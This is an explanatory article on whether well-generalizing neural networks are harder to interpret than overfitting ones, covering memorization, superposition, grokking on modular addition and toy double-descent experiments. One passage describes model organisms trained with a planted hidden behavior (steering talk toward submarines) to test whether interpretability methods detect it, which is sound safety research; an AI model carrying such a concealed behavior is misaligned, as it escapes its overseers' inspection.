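# Are Models That Generalize Well Harder to Interpret Than Models That Overfit?

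## What it means to generalize, to overfit and to be readable

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set by a training procedure. The procedure adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The trained network often works very well, but the people who built it usually cannot explain how. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies the numbers inside a network and changes some of them to see how its behavior changes.

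Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether networks that handle inputs they weren't trained on well are easier or harder to interpret. Some small networks become much easier to interpret once they have learned a general rule for their task. In language models, however, several interpretation methods work best when the last stage of training was too narrow, and they work less well as the training data become more varied. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of people using "generalize" and "interpret" to mean different things.

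### Rules, tables and ten points

Machine-learning researchers split their examples into training data, which they use to adjust the network's parameters, and test data, which they use only to check the result. A network generalizes when it performs well on inputs that were not in the training data.

Suppose the training data consists of the inputs 1 to 10, with the outputs 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 21. A lookup table with ten rows reproduces these outputs perfectly, and so does the rule "double the input and add one". But for the input 11, which is not in the training data, the rule gives 23 and the table has no row.

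The table memorizes, meaning it stores individual training examples instead of a rule that covers them. Overfitting is slightly different. It means fitting the training data in ways that do not help, or that hurt, on other data, and it is easiest to see when the data contain a mistake. Suppose someone wrote down 12 instead of 11 as the output for 5. The rule now misses one point by one. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through all ten points exactly, but at the input 11 it gives −187.

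*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) distinguishes overfitting from memorization, though people often use the words as synonyms. According to the paper, overfitting is sufficient for memorization but not necessary, since large language models memorize passages even when their training text contains very few duplicates.

A correct answer doesn't settle whether a model has memorized, either. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that produces the answer may have stored the digits or may have done the arithmetic. Their definition splits what a model holds about its data into information about that specific dataset, which they call unintended memorization, and information about the process that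 generated it, which they call generalization. The unintended memorization of a text x is

H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂),

where H is the length of the shortest encoding of x, θ is a reference model that approximates the true source of the data, and θ̂ is the trained model. In words: how much shorter does the encoding get when the trained model is available as well as the reference?

Morris and colleagues then trained models on random bit strings, which contain no rule to learn, and estimated that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a network with a million parameters could hold about 450 kilobytes of memorized data. On real text, their models memorized until this capacity was full. With larger datasets, unintended memorization fell and the models relied more on general patterns.

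Most real networks both memorize and generalize. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a rough consensus that successful models devote only a small fraction of their capacity to direct memorization. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorized wrong answers mixed in with correct ones, and found that the components that produce the general answers appear to be a subset of those that produce the memorized ones. A network can also move from memorizing to generalizing long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. Researchers call this late jump in test accuracy grokking.

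### What there is to read

A network processes numbers in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The numbers a network computes this way are its activations. Parameters stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input. The activations of one layer form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

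A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this noun is plural" or "there is a curve here". Features would be easier to study if each had its own neuron, and some image networks do have neurons that respond cleanly to curves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore think of a feature as a direction in activation space, a fixed mixture of neurons that can be more or less active. Barez and colleagues add the causal requirement that pushing the activations along the direction should change the related behavior. They also note that some features fit a curved surface better than a straight line, so directions are only a useful approximation.

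A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions, and the features share neurons. This causes interference, because an active feature makes every overlapping feature look slightly active too. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) explain in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that once features far outnumber the m dimensions, the largest overlap between two of them cannot fall below about 1/√m, or roughly 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions.

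Features interfere little when each is present in few inputs, because two rare features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this with tiny networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. The networks represented only the two most important features when all five were always present, but represented more when the features were rare. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. Barez and colleagues caution that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

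A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. A well-known example comes from transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Given the sequence A B C A B, a small transformer predicts C using two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The first head copies information about each item to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. The second head starts from the latest B, finds that position, and raises the score of C as the next item.

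### Ways of reading

Ablation removes a part of the network, or replaces its activations with zeros, averages or values from another input, and measures the effect on the output. If the behavior collapses, the part was necessary. To test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it and check whether the behavior survives. An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the part was unused, because another part may do the same job.

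A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from the network's activations. High accuracy means that information about the property can be extracted from the activations, but a probe alone cannot show whether the network uses that information.

Sparse autoencoders are a response to superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. In its standard form the training minimizes

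‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the original vector of activations, z lists the strength of every feature in the dictionary, and D(z) is the vector rebuilt from z. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes heavy use of the dictionary, with λ setting the balance. A person or a language model then inspects the inputs on which a feature is strongest and proposes a name for it. Since the autoencoder is itself a trained network, it can generalize well or badly too. Those in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trained on activations from text alone and still worked on images.

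The last step of a language model turns its final activations into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that same step to activations from an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest there. It needs no training, but it is less reliable where earlier layers organize information differently from the last one.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h while the model runs, changing h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of inputs and subtract one average from the other. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has some causal influence, although adding v may also disturb other features.

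Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after further training. In a simple version, the researcher runs both models on the same text, subtracts the old activations from the new ones, and reads the difference with the logit lens or uses it for steering.

### Three senses of "harder to interpret"

"Interpretable" often means that a person can look at a model's features and name them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured this by collecting human judgments on neurons of DINOv2, an image model, and treated readability as a property of the model's features as a whole. Its pilot study found that, for a fixed budget, judging more neurons gives a better estimate of readability than judging fewer neurons more carefully.

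A more demanding goal is a complete account of a computation. Barez and colleagues score completeness separately from human interpretability, and say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behavior's variance. Another measure is the size of the smallest circuit that can still perform the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared this size in ordinary transformers and in ones where most weights are zero, and found that the circuits were about sixteen times smaller in the sparse models.

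Safety researchers often want instead to recover a fact that the experimenter has planted. They train a model organism, a model with a deliberately installed behavior, and check whether a reading method reveals that behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, for example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to bring up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. In their steering tests, a language model that did not know about the submarines read the steered text and guessed what the behavior was. A second language model, which did know, graded the guess from 1 to 5.

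A model can be easy to read in one of these senses and hard in another. Each row of the ten-row table is easy to name ("the answer for 7"), but a full description of the table is as long as the table itself. A list of thousands of named features doesn't show how the network combines them. And a reader can detect a planted interest in submarines from a few telltale words without knowing anything about the computation behind it. Readability also depends on the method used. Sparse autoencoders are a standard tool for finding features that people can name, but Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results because they gave so little valid signal about planted behaviors.

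### Why generalization might help, and why it might hurt

A network that has learned a rule should leave less to explain than one that has memorized a table of examples, because the rule is shorter. In Freeborn's terms, a hypothesis H compresses the data D only if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), that is, if the rule plus whatever it leaves unexplained takes fewer bits to write down than the data. The description of a memorizing network grows with every added example, while the description of "double and add one" stays the same for ten points or ten million. The argument's weakness is that a short description may still be unfamiliar. A network can compress its training images with a shortcut, such as using the background instead of the object. Freeborn thinks that learned representations often don't match the natural variables of a problem, and that competence tends to be split into fragments that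 each work locally.

The opposite expectation is based on the breadth of training. A network with one task can devote its neurons to that task, whereas a network trained on a large part of the internet has to represent a huge number of things, most of them rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence. Language models have information about them, although their names presumably make up far less than one token in a million. Rare features interfere with each other least when they share neurons, so broad training should make the same units serve many tasks and make each unit harder to read. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, and among their toy networks of equal width, those with more superposition had lower error. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports the hypothesis that the problem gets worse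 as models grow. By the same reasoning, the effects of narrow finetuning, which is further training on data that all concern one topic or behavior, should be easier to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does find readable traces, but suggests that they may be a form of overfitting. The support for this expectation is mostly indirect, because superposition in a toy network doesn't measure how well anyone can read a large one.

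Both arguments could be right. The argument from short rules is about a single task, and compares a network that has found the rule with one that hasn't. The argument from crowding is about networks that learn more tasks. A language model might well have a compact rule for addition that runs on neurons also used for French verbs.

A clean test would compare two models that differ only in the breadth of their training, but such pairs are hard to make. More varied data usually means more data, and by the capacity argument of Morris and colleagues, more data alone moves a model of fixed size away from memorization. Broader training also often makes a model more capable, and developers often give it to larger models. Size, however, is a poor measure of how hard a model is to interpret. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit across six models and found that the design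 of the attention heads predicted the shape of a circuit better than the number of parameters did. Greater capability can also come with either lower or higher interpretability. In the weight-sparse transformers, setting more weights to zero made a model of a given size easier to interpret but less capable, while enlarging the model with the number of nonzero weights held fixed improved both.

With planted behaviors, the main confound is the strength of the behavior. A model that talks about submarines more often is easier to catch, whatever its training did to its internals. Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured how often each model showed its behavior on prompts meant to trigger it, and tuned the training until nearly all versions of the same behavior came within six percentage points of a reference version. To do this, they had to vary the learning rate and the amount of training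 data between versions.

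## Modular addition: a network that memorizes first and generalizes later

In grokking, a network memorizes its training data early in training and generalizes much later. This allows a nearly clean comparison between memorizing and generalizing, because the data, architecture and starting weights stay the same. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using networks trained on small datasets generated by algorithmic rules. Test accuracy rose from chance to perfect, sometimes well after the networks had overfitted, and networks with smaller training sets needed more training to reach that point.

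*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what changes inside such a network when the task is addition modulo 113. This is addition in which the count returns to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

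The layer has four attention heads followed by a block of 512 neurons. Each number is a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Training assigns each symbol a vector of 128 numbers, called its embedding. The output is a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. Training included weight decay of strength 1, which pulls every parameter toward zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero. Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then climbed to nearly 100%.

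### Addition as rotation

After the jump, the network adds numbers by rotating. It represents each number a as a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to a number turns it through k full circles and returns it to the same point. Rotation therefore handles the wrap-around that makes modular addition awkward on a number line.

The embedding carries out the first step by turning the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and neurons then combine these with two identities from school trigonometry:

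cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This is the hard part, because the identities need products and a weighted sum cannot multiply its inputs. The last step compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constant, so the output weights can store them and the network only needs to take a weighted sum. A cosine is largest at an angle of zero, which here means that c equals a + b modulo 113.

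A small example is addition modulo 5 with k = 1, where each number sits 72° after the previous one. To add 3 and 4, start with 3 at 216°, which has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 at 288°, which has the coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives about −0.81 and the second about 0.59. The point (−0.81, 0.59) lies at 144°, which is the position of 2. The logits are cos(2π(7−c)/5):

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
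| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbors about 0.998, so a little noise could put a neighbor ahead. The network adds the cosines for several frequencies, which all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. If the five frequencies it learned had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbors about −2.

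### The evidence for the algorithm

A Fourier transform splits a sequence of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, which the paper calls the key frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, reproduces 95% of the variance in the logits over all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c. The output weights use ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The trigonometric identities explain 93 to 98% of the variance along these directions. Single neurons are fairly simple too, since a formula in one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512.

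A formula can fit well without describing what the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing any one key frequency from the logits considerably raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance, lowering the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. When they replaced the 433 well-fitted neurons with their formulas and left the other 79 alone, the loss rose by only 3%, which makes this a very good account of a trained network.

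### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could look for the rule in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two measures they defined. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the key frequencies, so it is low when the rule alone can do the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the logits keep everything except the key frequencies, so it is low when something other than the rule produces the right answers.

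| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

At first the network gets its training answers right without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it comes to rely on the rule for those same answers, while the total size of its parameters shrinks. Test accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution.

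The network therefore contains the rule well before test accuracy rises. Shortly before the cleanup, it still fails on new pairs, but someone who knew which frequencies to look for could already find the rule in it. Knowing the frequencies is a big requirement, because both measures take them from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when test accuracy will jump.

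### Why weight decay favors the rule

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so accuracy on those data gives training no reason to switch. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by the size of the parameters each solution needs. Training minimizes

L(θ) = L_fit(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α sets the strength of weight decay. The first term keeps rewarding larger logits for the right answers even when every answer is already right. The second term penalizes the large parameters that produce them. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it gets large logits out of small parameters. When two circuits both fit the data, training can lower the total by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other.

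A memorized table needs new parameters for each added training example, but the rule does not. This is the earlier argument about short descriptions, with parameter size in place of bits. It implies a critical dataset size, below which memorizing requires less parameter size than the rule and above which it requires more. The delay has a separate cause: the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes. In a simple simulation where both solutions grew at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss and there was no grokking.

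To study memorization alone, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To study the rule alone, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric terms. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger parameters to produce the same logits, but the rule-based networks did not. Results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller parameters than the rule-based ones for the same logits.

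The theory also predicted that a network that has grokked will return to memorizing if its training continues on a small enough subset of the data. Varma and colleagues found that it does, and called this ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero around a critical subset size, which did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near that size, at least 6 of 200 networks ended up with intermediate test accuracy, including one that settled at 83%.

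Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, extended this kind of explanation to the length of the delay. Up to a constant factor, they derive

delay ≈ (1/γ) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

where γ is the rate at which the training procedure shrinks the parameters, and the ratio compares their squared size after memorizing with that after generalizing. Doubling the weight decay should then roughly halve the wait. Their 293 training runs agree well with the formula. On one task, sparse parity, the final parameters were larger than the memorizing ones, and none of 15 runs showed a delay.

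Grokking can occur without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that training without weight decay also favors small parameters, but more weakly. Their explanation also assumes two well-separated kinds of solution, whereas they expect a language model to contain many circuits that vary widely in how large their parameters must be and how quickly the model learns them.

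A network can learn a rule without the late jump. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used an analysis of how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the gap between training and test loss disappears with enough training data. For interpretability, the solution the network ends up with matters more than the delay, which mainly makes the memorizing and generalizing solutions easier to tell apart.

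### Which frequencies, and where in the network

The task does not single out the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how training selects frequencies in a simpler network without attention, which adds modulo 23 with 512 neurons. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron is the one that starts out largest and whose input and output waves are closest to being aligned. He and colleagues proved that it grows exponentially faster than the others, until the neuron responds to that frequency alone.

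A single neuron of this kind gives a noisy answer, but neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread starting angles, so their errors cancel as in a majority vote. Each neuron's frequency depends on the random starting weights, but the single-frequency pattern appears in every run.

He and colleagues usually trained on all 529 pairs, partly because this makes the model easier to interpret. That leaves no held-out pairs for measuring test accuracy. Their very readable network has certainly learned the structure of the task, but they trained it on every case.

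Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, looked for where in the network the change from memorizing to generalizing occurs. A recent proposal was that the neuron blocks memorize first and attention takes over when the network generalizes. Yang trained two-layer transformers to add modulo 47 and compared the last saved copy that had only memorized with the first that generalized and continued to do so. Yang replaced the activations of every combination of parts with their averages to calculate how much each part contributed to correct answers. Yang also trained control networks on less data, which never generalized, to measure how much these contributions change without generalization.

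All the parts became more useful on new inputs. Relative to the controls, the embeddings gained 0.99 bits of information about the right answer per example, attention gained 1.01 and the neuron blocks 0.85. When the network had only memorized, attention contributed more than the neuron blocks, the opposite of the proposal. In the first attention layer, a few Fourier components accounted for 67 to 92 percent of the gain, depending on how Yang replaced the activations. Yang concludes that grokking recodes an existing circuit spread across the network. If so, the network has no separate memory module that a researcher could examine and compare with the rule.

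### Are generalizing networks easier to read?

There is a nearly complete account of how the network gets its answers at epoch 14,000, but none of how the same network gets them at epoch 1,400. This doesn't establish that the memorizing solution is harder to interpret, because nobody in this line of work decoded it and found it messy. Nanda and colleagues assumed that it "should be spread out in the Fourier domain" and measured it by what still worked after they removed the key frequencies. Varma and colleagues measured the size of its parameters. Neither measurement shows how a memorizing network retrieves the answer to 100 + 20.

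The memorizing solution might therefore be unreadable, or it might be readable in terms that nobody tried. Some toy networks, for example, store individual data points as identifiable features. There may also be little to find if, as with the ten-row table, no explanation is shorter than the list of answers, which here has about 3,800 entries. In a series on how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers how pure memorization limits the possible kinds of explanation.

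The choice of task also made the network easier to interpret. Researchers use modular addition because it is small enough to check exhaustively and its mathematics is well understood. They already had the right tool for reading the network, the Fourier transform. Without it, the trained network's embedding would look like 113 rows of irregular numbers. So the network was interpretable partly because it learned a rule based on mathematics that researchers already knew. Another network could generalize just as well using a rule for which nobody has a convenient notation. Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis still took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

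#### One rule, several implementations

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks can implement even this rule in more than one way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. When they fixed the attention so that it treated all positions equally, a network learned a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza".

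The pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. The network can work out the sum from that line. This needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, where the clock needs products. The drawback is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the center itself. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the same point, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network gets around this by using several circles with different frequencies. With only one circle left in place, it got 32.8% of the sums right, while the whole network got all of them right.

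The two methods predict different logits:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

In the network with fixed attention, the clock formula explains about 75% of the variance in the logits when one circle is isolated, and the pizza formula explains about 99%. Barez and colleagues call 60 to 80% typical for a circuit, so a researcher who knew only the clock might well have accepted 75% and described the wrong mechanism. Test accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, because clock and pizza networks both get every sum right. The method a network learns depends on details of its design. When Zhong and colleagues gradually turned attention back on, the networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks switched later.

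Many networks used neither method. Among networks with perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% of those with one layer arranged their embeddings in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The criterion was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular. Others placed the numbers along a line or on a complicated three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these for later. Of the results on modular addition, this is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that generalizing makes a network readable, because all of these networks generalize perfectly and most lack the structure that made the famous example easy to read.

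*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the variety is partly superficial. It describes clock and pizza networks as two versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem combines partial clues about a number. For example, a number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5 must be 14. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency supplies one clue. In a network that adds modulo 59, for instance, a group with frequency 15 responds to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 ≈ 3.9. Adding the groups' outputs together leaves one answer. At this level of description, the two kinds of network do the same thing and differ only in how each group computes its clue.

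#### Generalizing without becoming readable

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) compares networks that generalized with networks that memorized under the same training recipe. Ootani trained an 11,856-parameter transformer to add single digits, with 42 random seeds for each of two moduli, and measured how strongly the correct answer's logit, plotted over all pairs of inputs, concentrates on a single frequency. For addition modulo 10, this concentration averaged 0.21 in the 5 networks that generalized and 0.06 in the 37 that memorized.

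Ootani calls this apparent confirmation of the pattern partly definitional. The task is periodic, so a network that answers correctly will have periodic outputs whatever happens inside it. It is more informative that the embeddings did not form the expected Fourier circle, even in networks that generalized. Ootani also warns against relying on single runs. Changing only the number of processor threads, which affects how the computer rounds its sums, changed whether the network grokked for 49 of 300 seeds.

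Weight decay complicates the comparison further. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, it pushes the network toward the rule and also removes everything else, so the network becomes tidier as it generalizes. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) found a case in which these two changes did not happen together. They trained a graph network, which passes messages between connected points, to compute shortest paths, using a penalty that pushes unneeded parameters to zero.

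The network did well on new, much larger graphs after about 1,000 epochs. Ten of its 18,240 connections eventually formed a circuit that did as well alone as the whole network, but it did not work alone until about epoch 3,000. Before that, the network relied on a much larger circuit that generalized just as well. The extra connections were part of the solution, not leftover memorization, and the penalty gradually made them unnecessary. The network became easier to interpret after it had learned to generalize, and for a different reason.

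A late jump in test accuracy doesn't guarantee a particular mechanism either. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on artificial facts that the model has to combine in two steps, as in "When was Barack's wife born?" Using the logit lens, they found the intermediate answer (here, Michelle) in the middle layers of a network that grokked, which answered new questions reliably after about a million training steps. A second network, trained on additional questions that used each fact in both positions, reached the same result by the same path within 300,000 steps, without grokking.

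A third network had extra practice only with facts in the second position. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the logit lens did not show it reaching its correct answers through the intermediate answer. The logit lens can miss information, so this result alone might reflect a failure of the method, but further training on new facts suggests that the difference was real. The networks in which the intermediate answer was readable could often use a new fact in the first step, though not in the second. The third network memorized the new facts but could not combine them with the old ones at all. This difference in how far the networks generalized had shown up in the logit lens but not in the original test questions.

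## A toy network that stores either data points or features

Nobody has worked out how the modular-addition network retrieves its memorized answers, but in a simpler setting, the inside of a memorizing network turned out to be very orderly. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained tiny networks and found that the memorizing ones store whole training examples in superposition, much as generalizing ones store features. The main experiment varied the number of training examples, T, and kept the architecture, training recipe and data-generating process the same.

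Each example is a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an example contains ten features on average. Henighan and colleagues rescaled every example to length 1, which makes memorizing easier. The features are artificial, so the experimenters know all of them, which is never true of a real network.

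The network has to squeeze each input x into two numbers, h, and rebuild the input from them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and 10,000 columns, and each column is the direction that represents one feature. The vector b contains one constant per feature, called a bias, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, averaged over the training examples:

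L = (1/T) Σₓ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The network has only two hidden dimensions, so everything it stores can be shown on flat plots. One plot shows the 10,000 columns of W, and another shows the hidden vectors h of the training examples. Readability here mostly means whether a person recognizes a pattern in either plot.

### Polygons of examples and a pentagon of features

With few training examples, the hidden vectors of the examples form a regular polygon with T corners, while the features are scattered irregularly. With many examples, five of the features form a pentagon and the network barely represents the other 9,995.

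A case with five examples shows how a polygon lets the network memorize. Suppose no two examples share a feature, which is likely because each contains only about ten of the 10,000. Their hidden vectors point 72° apart and have a squared length of 1.45. When the input is the first example, multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of its hidden vector with each of the five. This gives 1.45 for the first example itself, 0.45 for its two neighbors and −1.17 for the other two. The biases subtract 0.45 from each, which leaves 1, 0 and −1.62. ReLU turns the last value into 0, so the output is exactly the first example. With more corners, the angle between neighbors is smaller, so the vectors have to be longer to keep them apart. With unlimited numerical precision, a polygon could store any number of such examples.

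To track the change between the two arrangements, Henighan and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each example has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all examples, including i. An example at right angles to all the others scores 1, and two examples with identical hidden vectors score 1/2 each. For five vectors of length 1 in a regular pentagon, the products with the first vector are the cosines of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°:

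| Angle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Square | 1 | 0.095 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.095 |

The squares add up to 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5. Together, the five vectors use 5 × 2/5 = 2 dimensions, the total available. In a polygon with T corners, each example has D = 2/T, and the networks trained on few examples match this value.

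The same formula works for features, with the columns of W in place of the hidden vectors. Shi, Li and colleagues call the result feature capacity in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). In the networks trained on many examples, the five main features score noticeably less than 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the other 9,995 features, whose small contributions together make up a significant part of the denominator.

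In this experiment, a network can generalize while barely reducing the loss. Every example has length 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. Five features out of 10,000 account for about 0.05% of that, so even a perfect pentagon would barely improve on outputting zeros. The pentagon still counts as generalizing because it applies to new examples, unlike the polygon of training examples.

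### The stage in between

At intermediate dataset sizes, neither plot is clean, and Henighan and colleagues describe these networks as messier and harder to interpret. Test loss also peaks at these sizes, at about 1.01, which is slightly worse than outputting zeros. Researchers use the term double descent when test loss gets worse before it gets better as the dataset or the model grows. Henighan and colleagues attribute the pattern here to the error that remains when a network compresses 10,000 features into two numbers. The data contain no wrong labels that could explain it.

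The peak also appeared in networks with more hidden dimensions. In networks with four hidden dimensions, longer training made the peak larger, and raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 1 removed it.

Two outside researchers replicated the experiment, and Henighan and colleagues published their comments with the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but at different dataset sizes and with a far higher peak:

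| | Original | Jermyn's replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate stage begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| General features appear | T ≈ 5,000 | T ≈ 20,000 |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Jermyn followed the published description and couldn't find the cause. Henighan and colleagues suspected a difference in some training setting but couldn't identify it either. In *More findings on maximal data dimension*, Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each ten times as likely to be present. He again found double descent and similar arrangements of features and examples, but the peak came at a dataset size one tenth as large. The three stages therefore look robust, but the exact sizes in the table seem to depend on the setup.

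Jermyn also tested what determines when general features appear. One hypothesis was that weight decay keeps the hidden vectors too short for the network to keep many examples apart. Stronger weight decay should then make general features appear sooner, but it had no visible effect. The other hypothesis was that a feature must occur several times, in different combinations, before training can separate it from the features around it. This fits the results much better. Across networks trained with very different feature frequencies, general features appeared once the dataset contained each feature about ten times, though this pattern held less closely in networks with more hidden dimensions.

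A network can also store data points and features at once. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. It stored four general features, and it stored the repeated example in place of the fifth. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and no general features.

A rough estimate of how many copies of an example a network needs to memorize it comes from comparing contributions to the loss. Each feature occurs about 30 times among 30,000 examples, and each example contains about ten features, so three copies of an example contribute as much to the loss as one general feature. In practice, two or three copies had no effect, but five were enough. The same argument correctly predicted that the required number of copies grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Some networks close to the threshold memorized a repeated example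 but lost it later in training.

### Looking for examples or for concepts

An overfitted network can be perfectly readable to someone who looks for training examples rather than concepts. When the toy network is trained on few examples, a plot of those examples shows a regular polygon and explains nearly everything the network does. A researcher who plotted only the network's features would conclude that overfitting had made it unreadable. The usual methods for finding features look for concepts that several inputs share, and a feature that responds to a single training example doesn't represent such a concept.

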